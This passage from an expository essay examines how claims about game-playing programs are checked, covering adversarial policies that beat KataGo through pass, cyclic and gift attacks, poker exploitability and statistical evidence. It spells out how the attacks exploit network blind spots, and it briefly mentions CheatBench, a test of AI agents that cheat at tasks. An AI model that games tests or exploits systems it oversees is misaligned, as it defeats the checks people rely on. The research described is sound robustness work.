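In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread opened by ernest (2023), one reader worried that the version of Edax Takizawa used for the Othello proof might still skip moves that a proof has to examine. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the setting in question affects only speed and that Edax already turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position exactly. He then read the modified code and approved it. His review answers the reader's objection, but it doesn't check the 1.5 billion results. Nobody had repeated the computation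 when Yamana wrote about it in November 2023. The proof and the playing program both depend on Edax, so an undetected bug in it could affect both.

Both teams argued that an isolated error would probably not change the final result, because other moves would usually make up for it. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) tested this on small Go boards by making their own solver accept wrong results. They injected 90,883 faults into about 23,000 runs, and only one changed a final answer. This is good evidence about random faults, but a programming mistake can affect many positions in the same way.

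Kharma and Schintke's work also shows how much a value can depend on the exact rules. Earlier solutions of small Go boards had mostly used a simplified rule about repeated positions. Kharma and Schintke used the stricter rule, common in computer Go, that no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. On the 4 × 7 board, this reduced Black's winning margin from 28 points to 12, although neither search had made an error. They also replayed the line of best play published with the earlier solution. All 31 moves were legal under the stricter rule, and Black still ended up with the whole board. But after Black's 25th move, White had a better reply that held Black to a 3-point win. Replaying the line couldn't reveal that the value had changed, because the line included only one White reply to each Black move.

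Kharma and Schintke published their solver and the exact commands for every run, which earlier teams that solved empty Go boards had not done. But unlike the Skolem functions for formulas, their proofs are not certificates that a separate program could check, so anyone who doubts a value has to run the search again.

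## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by a weak player

The perfect checkers and Othello programs depend on searches that proved the value of the starting position. Go on the full 19 × 19 board has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for such a search, so the best Go programs rely on what they learned from practice games. KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a much weaker program to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

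Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets a bonus called *komi*, 6.5 points in these games.

### Why every Go program can lose

The half point in the komi rules out draws, and a rule against recreating an earlier board position ensures that every game ends. The player of one color can therefore always win with perfect play, just as the first player can from ten counters. This argument doesn't establish which color that is, but a program playing the other color will lose to a perfect opponent. The claim "This program never loses, whichever color it plays" is therefore false of every possible Go program. The same claim can be true in checkers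 and Othello, where perfect play ends in a draw.

We therefore learn little about KataGo from a lost game alone, since a stronger program would beat it too. Wang and colleagues didn't want to count such a win as an attack, so they looked for an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats. They trained two, using only a fraction of the computation that went into KataGo. KataGo lost to them by making blunders that human players easily avoid.

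### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned Go much as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses these numbers to look ahead. Go programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, each of which normally adds one position to the tree. With one visit per move, KataGo plays straight from its network and is about as strong as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at somewhat more than 128 visits per move.

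The attack targeted a fixed policy, one frozen version of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. It was a much smaller neural network and started untrained. It played against the frozen program and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it. An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version, or to one with more search, whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

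The attacker also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply. Wang and colleagues replaced that assumption with KataGo's own network:

- At the attacker's turns, both kinds of search follow the move c with the largest value of V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).
- At the opponent's turns, an ordinary search follows the move with the smallest value of V(c) − α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).
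- At KataGo's turns, the attacker's search draws a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's network.

V(c) is the average estimate of the attacker's prospects over the positions already searched after c, and P(c) is the probability that the searching program's network gives to c. N counts the positions searched from the current one onward, n(c) counts those searched after c, and α is a constant. The second term directs the search toward promising moves that it has hardly examined yet. (The attacker's version leaves unfinished positions out of these counts and averages when it is KataGo's turn.)

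KataGo's policy is already fixed, so only its opponent is free to choose moves in this search, whereas both players are free to choose in an ordinary game of Go. The search is for moves that work against KataGo, and these can be bad moves against anyone else.

Drawing replies from the network is a good model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns. This multiplies the attacker's compute by the number of visits KataGo uses, and drawing replies from the network was enough for most of their results. Even running the full search can't predict every move, because KataGo's search involves chance. A replay may end differently, so they report win rates over many games. They also published game records on the *Adversarial policies in Go* website, where anyone can follow the losses move by move.

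### The pass attack and the scoring rules

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of what Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's training took.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and leaves some stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, the score depends on the stones on the board at that moment. The scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring the area around them, so the attacker's corner is enough to win. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it predicted on average that it would win by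 about 134 points, but one move later it lost by about 86.

Many Go players would object that KataGo had really won these games. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. That method would remove the scattered stones and put KataGo far ahead. Some readers suspected that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or had been set, to play the way humans do.

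Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off all of KataGo's options for human-style play. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules more than on any others. So it lost under the rules in force, which it had trained on. This answers the objection for the policy claim, because a claim that a program never loses has to specify what counts as a loss. The same games would not refute a claim about KataGo under human scoring. The attack had little practical importance, since it stopped working when KataGo used 32 visits per move.

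Wang and colleagues easily patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

The patch also gave KataGo a new weakness. In a position called *seki*, each side has stones that it will lose if it moves there first, so both players should leave it alone. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version isn't allowed to pass, so it moves in the seki, loses its stones, and loses the game by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues discovered this when one of their attackers began setting up such positions repeatedly. That attacker beat the patched program but lost to the original.

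### The cyclic attack

The attack that made the work well known came from training a new attacker against the patched program. It doesn't depend on passing or on how players count dead stones, because it captures a large group outright. It also works against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
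| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. Even the low end is remarkable for an opponent that plays so badly.

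Training this attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

One game the team analyzed shows how the attack works. KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead. KataGo's stones gradually formed a loop around this group, and from move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones until White's move 189. After that it could not save the loop or win the game, although play continued for another 109 moves. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for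 most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

Wu hypothesizes that information travels around the loop inside the network, which cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Such loops are rare in normal play, so few appeared in KataGo's training. People have little trouble with them. According to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move that saved the group.

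The attacker is a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it as both Black and White. In a month on an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped it much.

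Another team member, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo set up by somebody else. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. The method also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits per move. This kind of exploit is a plan that adapts to what the program does, rather than a fixed list of moves, so it works despite the randomness in KataGo's search and even works on related programs.

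### Claims that survive the defeats

It already followed from the half-point komi that KataGo could lose. The games refute more interesting policy claims, such as "KataGo at 4,096 visits loses only to better Go players" and "beating KataGo takes about as much computation as training it did." The amount of search is part of the policy, so Wang and colleagues had to play separate games against KataGo at ten million visits, which is a different policy from KataGo at 4,096.

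The defeats don't show which moves are best. The attacker's opening moves are bad by any ordinary standard, and KataGo's failure to punish them doesn't make them good. KataGo's own opening moves may have been excellent, since in the game above it had a winning position for at least 180 moves before it lost.

Finding where KataGo went wrong was a separate task that required an expert. Pelrine identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions. In five harder positions, from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. These judgments about moves are position claims. They rest on Pelrine's reading of the board, which is strong evidence but doesn't provide a complete strategy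 with an answer to every reply.

Wang and colleagues also built a position in which the right answer does have a short proof. Black has several separate groups and can win by joining them all, which traps a large white group. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black joins those two. Otherwise, Black joins any two. This rule answers every White move, so the position is a win for Black. Yet when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. Someone judging the position by these results would think it was fairly even.

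People still usually rely on strong programs to judge Go positions because proofs on the full board are so rare. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, includes twenty full-board positions checked with repeated engine searches. It states that these checks are "not a proof of unique winning play."

### Three definitions of robustness

If every Go program can lose, a useful standard must require less than never losing. Tseng, McLean and colleagues proposed three such standards in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Several of these researchers had also worked on the original attack.

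The first is *human robustness*. Its definition involves an all-knowing observer who can hand the program's decisions to an ordinarily skilled human at chosen moments. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer could never find moments at which the human, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. The observer only chooses when the human steps in. Without the observer, the human would have to know in advance where a superhuman program was about to fail.

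To show that a program falls short of this standard, someone has to record a loss and also show that a human would have done better from the same position. The second part is easy for the cyclic attack, because a human can capture the attacker's small group inside the loop before the loop is lost.

*Training-compute robustness* is the smallest amount of computation that can train an attacker to win a given share of its games against a program, while using no more computation per move than the program does. A program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so for a 50% win rate the figure can't be higher than the computation used to train the program. A successful attack shows that the figure is no higher than the computation used to train that attacker, but a failed attack doesn't show that the figure is high, because a different method might have worked. Tseng and colleagues point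 out that the original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Stopping the training early would have made KataGo seem much harder to beat than it was.

A program has *inference-compute robustness* if its results against an attacker improve quickly when it gets more computation for each move. Tseng and colleagues judge how quick the improvement is by comparing it with how quickly extra search helps the program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. A program that needs more search to beat a weak attacker than to beat its own copy isn't robust in this sense.

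### New versions, new attackers

In December 2022, Wu started adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training. About 0.08% of its practice games began from these positions, which he had largely prepared by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of its games against a new network playing without search, and it lost every game when the network searched deeply.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, this time against the newer networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops, but its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

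Tseng and colleagues continued this contest by training new attackers against each of three kinds of defense. The table lists these attackers. Its last column gives each attacker's total training computation, including that of the networks it started from, as a share of the defending program's.

| Program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
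| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | cyclic, from the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

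The December 2023 network had trained on cyclic positions for a year. The "gift" attack got around this training because it doesn't use them. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to take one back. The rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids.

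In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But an older cyclic attacker, trained for another 293 GPU-days, won 56% of its games against the new network, even at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also copied this attack by hand and, on the third attempt, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

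The nine rounds tested whether repeated training could exhaust the possible attacks. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on a mix of ordinary practice and games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final program won the great majority of its games against the nine attackers it had trained against, the original cyclic attacker and those from the first eight rounds. The attacker from the ninth round, which it hadn't trained against, won 42%. A separate attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training did make low-compute attacks harder. The training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final program lost about two thirds of its games against the version it had started from.

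KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks almost certainly all use convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighborhoods and so might have trouble recognizing a large loop. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits, but it still lost to cyclic attacks. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The attacker had more training than its target. It had used 2,632 GPU-days, most of them inherited from the original cyclic attacker, while the program had used only 563.

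Each row of the table describes a different program, even where the name KataGo stays the same. A patch changes the policy, so it creates a new policy claim, which the old exploits may no longer refute. The gift attack, for example, failed against the May 2024 network. If a patched program beats old attackers, that is good evidence that it can handle them, but much weaker evidence about attackers that nobody has trained yet. It is no evidence that the patch was harmless, as the seki example shows.

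### Claims about a way of training

People often draw a broader conclusion from such results, about the training method rather than one program. "This way of training yields a program that no weak player can beat" can mean at least two things. If it means that *every* program trained this way is safe from weak players, a single exploit refutes it. If it means that the method will *eventually* produce such a program, with enough computation or examples, it has the same form as "some short program never loses," and a single exploit doesn't refute it because its defender can always respond by training for longer.

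Some theory supports the second claim. Mathematicians have proved that certain idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A real program stops training after a limited time, so its loss doesn't contradict those proofs. The practical evidence is mixed. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders. Training against enough known attacks might therefore make a program safe. Training also increased the computation needed to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues guess that their attacker would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win more than 90% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, several times what the original attack took.

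Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the one KataGo had trained against. A human who can defend against one loop can defend against the others, but the networks seem to have learned the particular shapes in their training rather than the general idea. This is a reason to doubt that more examples of the same kind will be enough, though no single defeat could prove that they won't be.

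With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of the copies would aim for. They suggest training against varied opponents instead. They also suggest continually updating the program while attackers study it. The policy would then no longer be fixed, and an exploit recorded one day might not work the next.

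## Poker programs: when the policy is random

Poker players have to be unpredictable. If a player bet only with strong hands, opponents would fold whenever they saw a bet, so a good player also sometimes bluffs at random. This randomness changes what it takes to refute a policy claim, as a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors, shows.

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the opponent gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round on average. A single round can't show this, because paper also wins a third of the time against a player who chooses all three equally often, and no opponent can gain on average against that player. Every policy in this game can lose a round, so the useful claim about a policy is that no opponent gains against it on average, and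 one recorded loss doesn't refute that.

Refuting it by watching takes many rounds. The result of one round has a standard deviation of about 0.83, so the average over n rounds has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck, of 0.83/√n. A common convention is to rule out luck when a result is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The expected gain of 0.1 is that large when

n = (1.96 × 0.83 / 0.1)² ≈ 265.

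Even then the opponent has only about an even chance of passing the test, because actual results vary around the expected one. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 725 rounds. The number of rounds needed also grows with the square of the precision required. If the player chose rock 34% of the time and the others 33% each, the gain would be 0.01 per round, and an even chance of passing would take about 25,700 rounds.

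Anyone who can read the 40%, 30% and 30% in the player's code can do the calculation with one subtraction, without any rounds of play. The same calculation for poker is enormous.

### Best response and exploitability

Write σ for a fixed policy, τ for an opponent's strategy and u(σ, τ) for the average result of σ against τ. Whatever one side wins, the other loses. The *best response* to σ is the strategy that does best against it:

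b(σ) = the τ for which u(σ, τ) is smallest.

The *exploitability* of σ is how far its result against the best response falls below the game value v:

ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ)).

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. The best response to the player above is to play paper every time, and that player's exploitability is 0.1. A policy with zero exploitability averages at least the game value against every opponent. If both players have such policies, neither can gain by switching alone, and game theorists call the pair of policies a *Nash equilibrium*.

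A best response is tailored to one policy and can be terrible against others. Constant paper loses every round to constant scissors.

### Measuring exploitability exactly

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear on the table between rounds of betting. In the two-player *limit* version, the rules fix the size of every bet. The usual unit for wins and losses is the mbb, a thousandth of the *big blind*, the larger of two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb per hand in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

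The best response to a poker policy can't depend on the policy's hidden cards, so it has to choose the same action for every hand the policy might hold. But it can use the policy to calculate how likely each hand is, given the bets so far. The obvious way to compute the best response is to visit every state of the game once, which would take ten years at three billion states per second.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Their program follows only what both players can see and keeps a list of probabilities for all the hands the opponent might hold, instead of going through the game separately for each combination of private cards. They estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also treated suits as interchangeable wherever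 the difference had no effect, which made the game tree 21.5 times smaller.

They then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 422 mbb per hand, though several had played each other almost evenly. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300, while one that had lost to it by only about 3 mbb per hand was exploitable for 135. PULPO, exploitable for 399, won the event that rewarded total winnings because it was good at taking money from weak opponents.

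### Limit hold'em, "essentially solved"

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported a policy with an exploitability of 0.986 milli-big-blinds per hand in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Limit hold'em has fewer possible states than checkers, but it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ points at which a player must act without seeing the opponent's cards.

The CFR+ method has two policies repeatedly play each other and improve. For each action at each decision point, the program keeps a running total of *regret*, meaning how much better that action would have done than what the policy did. On the next pass, the policy chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. CFR+ never lets a total fall below zero, so an action that has looked bad for a long time comes back into use as soon as it does better than the policy. The computation took 1,579 passes over the whole game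 and ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

Nobody has to trust CFR+ to accept the result, because the best-response calculation evaluates only the finished policy. The calculation also supports a claim about the starting position. Bowling and colleagues' policy for the dealer's seat guarantees the dealer at least 87.7 mbb per hand on average, and their policy for the other seat holds any dealer to at most 89.7. The value of the game to the dealer lies between these numbers, just as upper and lower bounds fixed the value of the checkers openings. Later positions in poker have no single value of this kind, so Bowling and colleagues consider "strongly solved" undefined for such games.

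The policy isn't perfect, so they called the game "essentially" weakly solved and argued that nobody could notice the difference in a lifetime. Imagine someone who plays the best response without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone moves the lifetime average by

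1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or more in the policy's favor one time in 20. (The factor is 1.64 rather than 1.96 because this test looks in one direction only.) A policy with an exploitability below about 1 mbb therefore has at least a one-in-20 chance of finishing ahead of its worst possible opponent.

This is a sensible standard for human play, but it only tests whether a player would notice an exploit, so meeting it doesn't show that none exists. The best response exists, and its average winnings are known to three digits. A computer playing 1,000 hands a second would play the 61 million hands in 17 hours.

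Bowling and colleagues named their program Cepheus. In an extended version of the paper (2017), they compared how much older programs lose to a best response with how much they lose to Cepheus, in mbb per hand:

| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
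| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 did somewhat better against Cepheus than its predecessor, but it was far more exploitable. An almost perfect opponent is a poor test of exploitability because it plays a strategy that is safe against everyone and doesn't target a particular program's weaknesses. The losses to Cepheus were small and hard to measure, so each match had a million deals, and the programs played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither could profit from better cards. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have left an uncertainty of ±31 mbb, larger than most of the differences being measured.

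### No-limit programs and a simple attacker

In *no-limit* hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. For years, researchers could judge no-limit programs only by having them play each other.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead tried a crude attacker called *local best response* (LBR), which can look up how the policy would play any hand. LBR starts by treating all possible opposing hands as equally likely. After each of the policy's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the policy would have taken that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

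LBR then chooses its own action as if nobody will bet again. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, a the size of a raise, f the probability that the policy folds to it, and w LBR's chance of having the better hand at the end. Folding is worth 0, and the other options are worth

calling: wP − (1 − w)c

raising: fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

where w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands with which the policy wouldn't fold. LBR takes the option with the highest value. It is a legal way to play, so it can't win more on average than the best response. Whatever it wins is therefore a *lower bound* on exploitability.

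The bounds were very large. In the 2016 competition, fewer than 24 mbb per hand had decided each match among the top three programs. With the settings that worked best against each program, LBR won 4,020 mbb per hand from Slumbot, which had come second, and 3,302 from Act1, which had come third. It won about 4,800 and 5,100 from two older Hyperborean programs. All four would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. (The 2016 winner wasn't among the programs tested.)

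Lisý and Bowling trace most of these losses to a shortcut that all four programs used to make the game small enough to solve. Each program grouped similar hands and played every hand in a group the same way. LBR still won most of its money when limited to common bet sizes that the programs had almost certainly prepared for, so unfamiliar bets can't have been the main problem. The programs in the competition shared the shortcut, and none of them searched for hands that an opponent had grouped badly.

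A lower bound is useful only when it is high. LBR won 5,062 mbb per hand from Hyperborean 2013 when it called through the first two rounds, but only 619 when it could use all 56 of its bet sizes from the first round, because it bet too much before it had any information. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that didn't group hands at all. LBR lost 536 mbb per hand to it when restricted to four actions, though a full best response with the same four actions would have won 90. With more bet sizes, LBR won 2,403.

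DeepStack is a no-limit program that has beaten professional players. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that LBR lost more than 350 mbb per hand to it under a variety of settings. The paper concludes that either an attacker must look further ahead to find the program's weaknesses, or the program is much less exploitable than the earlier ones. The four-action test shows that the first explanation is a real possibility. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes replacing LBR's handwritten rule with an attacker that learns and searches, much like the ones that beat KataGo.

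### Why a short witness can disappear

An exploit against a deterministic policy can be a fixed list of moves, because the policy always responds to the same moves in the same way. Against a random policy, a good attacker has to react to what the policy does. Suppose a program tosses a coin 20 times, showing each result, and loses if its opponent correctly names every result after seeing it. A list of 20 answers written in advance wins about once in a million games, while an opponent who follows the rule "say what the coin shows" always wins.

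That rule is short, but nothing guarantees that a short rule exists. In general, an attacking strategy needs an answer for every sequence of random choices, and 20 coin tosses already allow 1,048,576 sequences. Denying the claim "no opponent beats π at least half the time" means asserting

∃y₁ Rr₁ ∃y₂ Rr₂ … ∃yₖ Rrₖ : π loses with probability at least ½

where the y's are the attacker's moves, the r's are the policy's random choices, and R means "for a random choice of". The quantifiers alternate again, as they do in a position claim, with chance in place of the second player.

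*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) introduced this kind of problem. One player chooses moves, the other, "nature", only tosses coins, and the question is whether the first player can win with probability at least ½. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so in general it is as hard as judging a position between two skilled players. A coin-tossing player is about the simplest random policy, but the claim that no opponent can beat it at least half the time is in the same class as position claims. The coNP result for policy claims holds only for deterministic policies.

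Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes a later result that the problem stays PSPACE-hard even without close calls, when the best strategy either wins every time or almost never wins.

In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study planning with actions whose effects are uncertain, which is also a game against chance. They point out that sometimes every successful plan is exponentially long. An attack might then exist but be too long for anyone to write down or give to someone else to check.

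The problem becomes easier if the attacker must be a short program. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) separates finding a short plan from evaluating one. Deciding whether a given short plan succeeds with at least a required probability is complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether most of a set of equally likely outcomes are favorable. Deciding whether any short plan succeeds with that probability is complete for NP^PP, in which one guesses a plan and then evaluates it this way. Both classes lie inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect them to be smaller.

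PP is still a hard class, because a plan only has to succeed 50.0000001% of the time to have a majority. If the margin isn't tiny, though, a sample is enough to detect it.

### Statistical witnesses and recorded seeds

A short attacking program and a record of enough games together make a *statistical witness*. LBR's decision rule, for example, fits in 15 lines, and Lisý and Bowling ran it for 100,000 hands against each competition program. Anyone with access to those programs can repeat the test on new hands, though the numbers will differ slightly. There is always a small probability that luck produced the result, but LBR's average win was so many times larger than its margin of error that luck isn't a serious explanation.

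Replaying a loss also requires the program to make the same random choices. A computer normally generates these from a starting number called a *seed*, so if someone records the seed, the program can make the same choices again. A policy with a fixed seed is deterministic, which makes a recorded loss exactly repeatable. This applies both to poker programs and to language models that pick words by random sampling. The seed may not be enough if the program depends on anything else that varies. For example, a program that searches until its time runs out may choose a different move on a faster computer.

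An exact replay proves that the loss happened, but not that losses are common. Even a perfect rock-paper-scissors policy loses ten rounds in a row to an opponent who always plays paper for about one seed in 59,000. Someone could try seeds until they found such a loss and publish only that one, and the replay would be genuine but would not be evidence of a weakness in the policy.

The same problem arises when someone picks the best of many attackers by their scores, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Bowling and colleagues faced it when measuring how well people played against Cepheus on their website. They divided each person's games into two sets, ranked the players on one set, and measured how each group did on the other, where the top fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand.

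Deciding when to stop based on the results can also be misleading. The threshold of 1.96 standard errors is valid only if the number of rounds is fixed beforehand. A person who checks after every round and stops as soon as the result passes the threshold will eventually appear to have an advantage over any policy, even a perfect one.

Fixing the number of games in advance avoids this. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) wanted to show that a new program for the card game Legends of Code and Magic was slightly better than ByteRL, the 2022 champion. A match of 1,000 games would have had a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Rubin chose the program's settings, the number of games and the block of seeds before starting. The new program won 51.35% of 10,000 games, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.37% to 52.33%.

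That match measured strength against only one opponent. Rubin also trained attackers against ByteRL and two versions of the new program that used less search. Once training had leveled off, the attackers won 90.1% of their games against ByteRL, but 61.9% and 69.3% against the other two, one of which had played ByteRL almost exactly even. These figures are averages of the last five evaluations, because the single best result would have been partly luck (against ByteRL, it was 97.0%). Like LBR's winnings, they are only lower bounds on how exploitable the programs are. Nobody has trained an attacker against the version that played the 10,000 games.

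*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a statistical test that allows repeated checking. Its poker program tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes, but any departure from equilibrium play makes the program exploitable too. The program can only observe the opponent's habits, so it computes confidence intervals for them that are wide enough that, against a fixed opponent, the chance that any of them is *ever* wrong is at most 5%. It can therefore check the data any number of times, but it learns slowly. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10% takes about 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match provides only tens for each type of situation.

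The program can check its own policy without statistics. Before adopting a new policy, it computes the exact best response to that policy and rejects it if its exploitability exceeds a limit, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment. A wrong guess about the opponent can make the program miss a profit, but it can't push the expected loss past the limit (apart from a small numerical error in the game value). A simpler method, which used the same guesses but played a best response to them half the time, reached an exploitability of 2.04.

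Li and Huang tested the guarantee on 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents, including one that played the exact best response to every new policy, and found no violation. This mainly tests the code, because the guarantee follows from the calculation. The calculation takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, but is still infeasible in no-limit hold'em.

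## Showing that a single move was a mistake

A player who starts from eight counters, even with perfect play, loses to any competent opponent, so no move caused the loss. "The policy erred here" therefore claims both that the policy fails from this situation, which a replay can settle, and that something better was available, which is a position claim. People who test policies in order to repair them need to establish both, because no repair can prevent an unavoidable failure, such as a collision that no driver could have escaped.

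### Bugs in learned policies

In the simplest kind of planning, there is no opponent and every action has one known result. A *plan* is a list of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. A learned policy skips the search for a plan and picks one action at a time, usually with a neural network.

Earlier testers had looked for events that made such a policy fail. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, objected that the policy is not to blame if the failure was unavoidable. They call a state s a *bug* in the policy π if

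V^π(s) ≠ V*(s),

where V^π(s) is the result that π achieves from s and V*(s) is the best result that any policy could achieve. The result may be whether the policy reaches the goal, or how much its plan costs.

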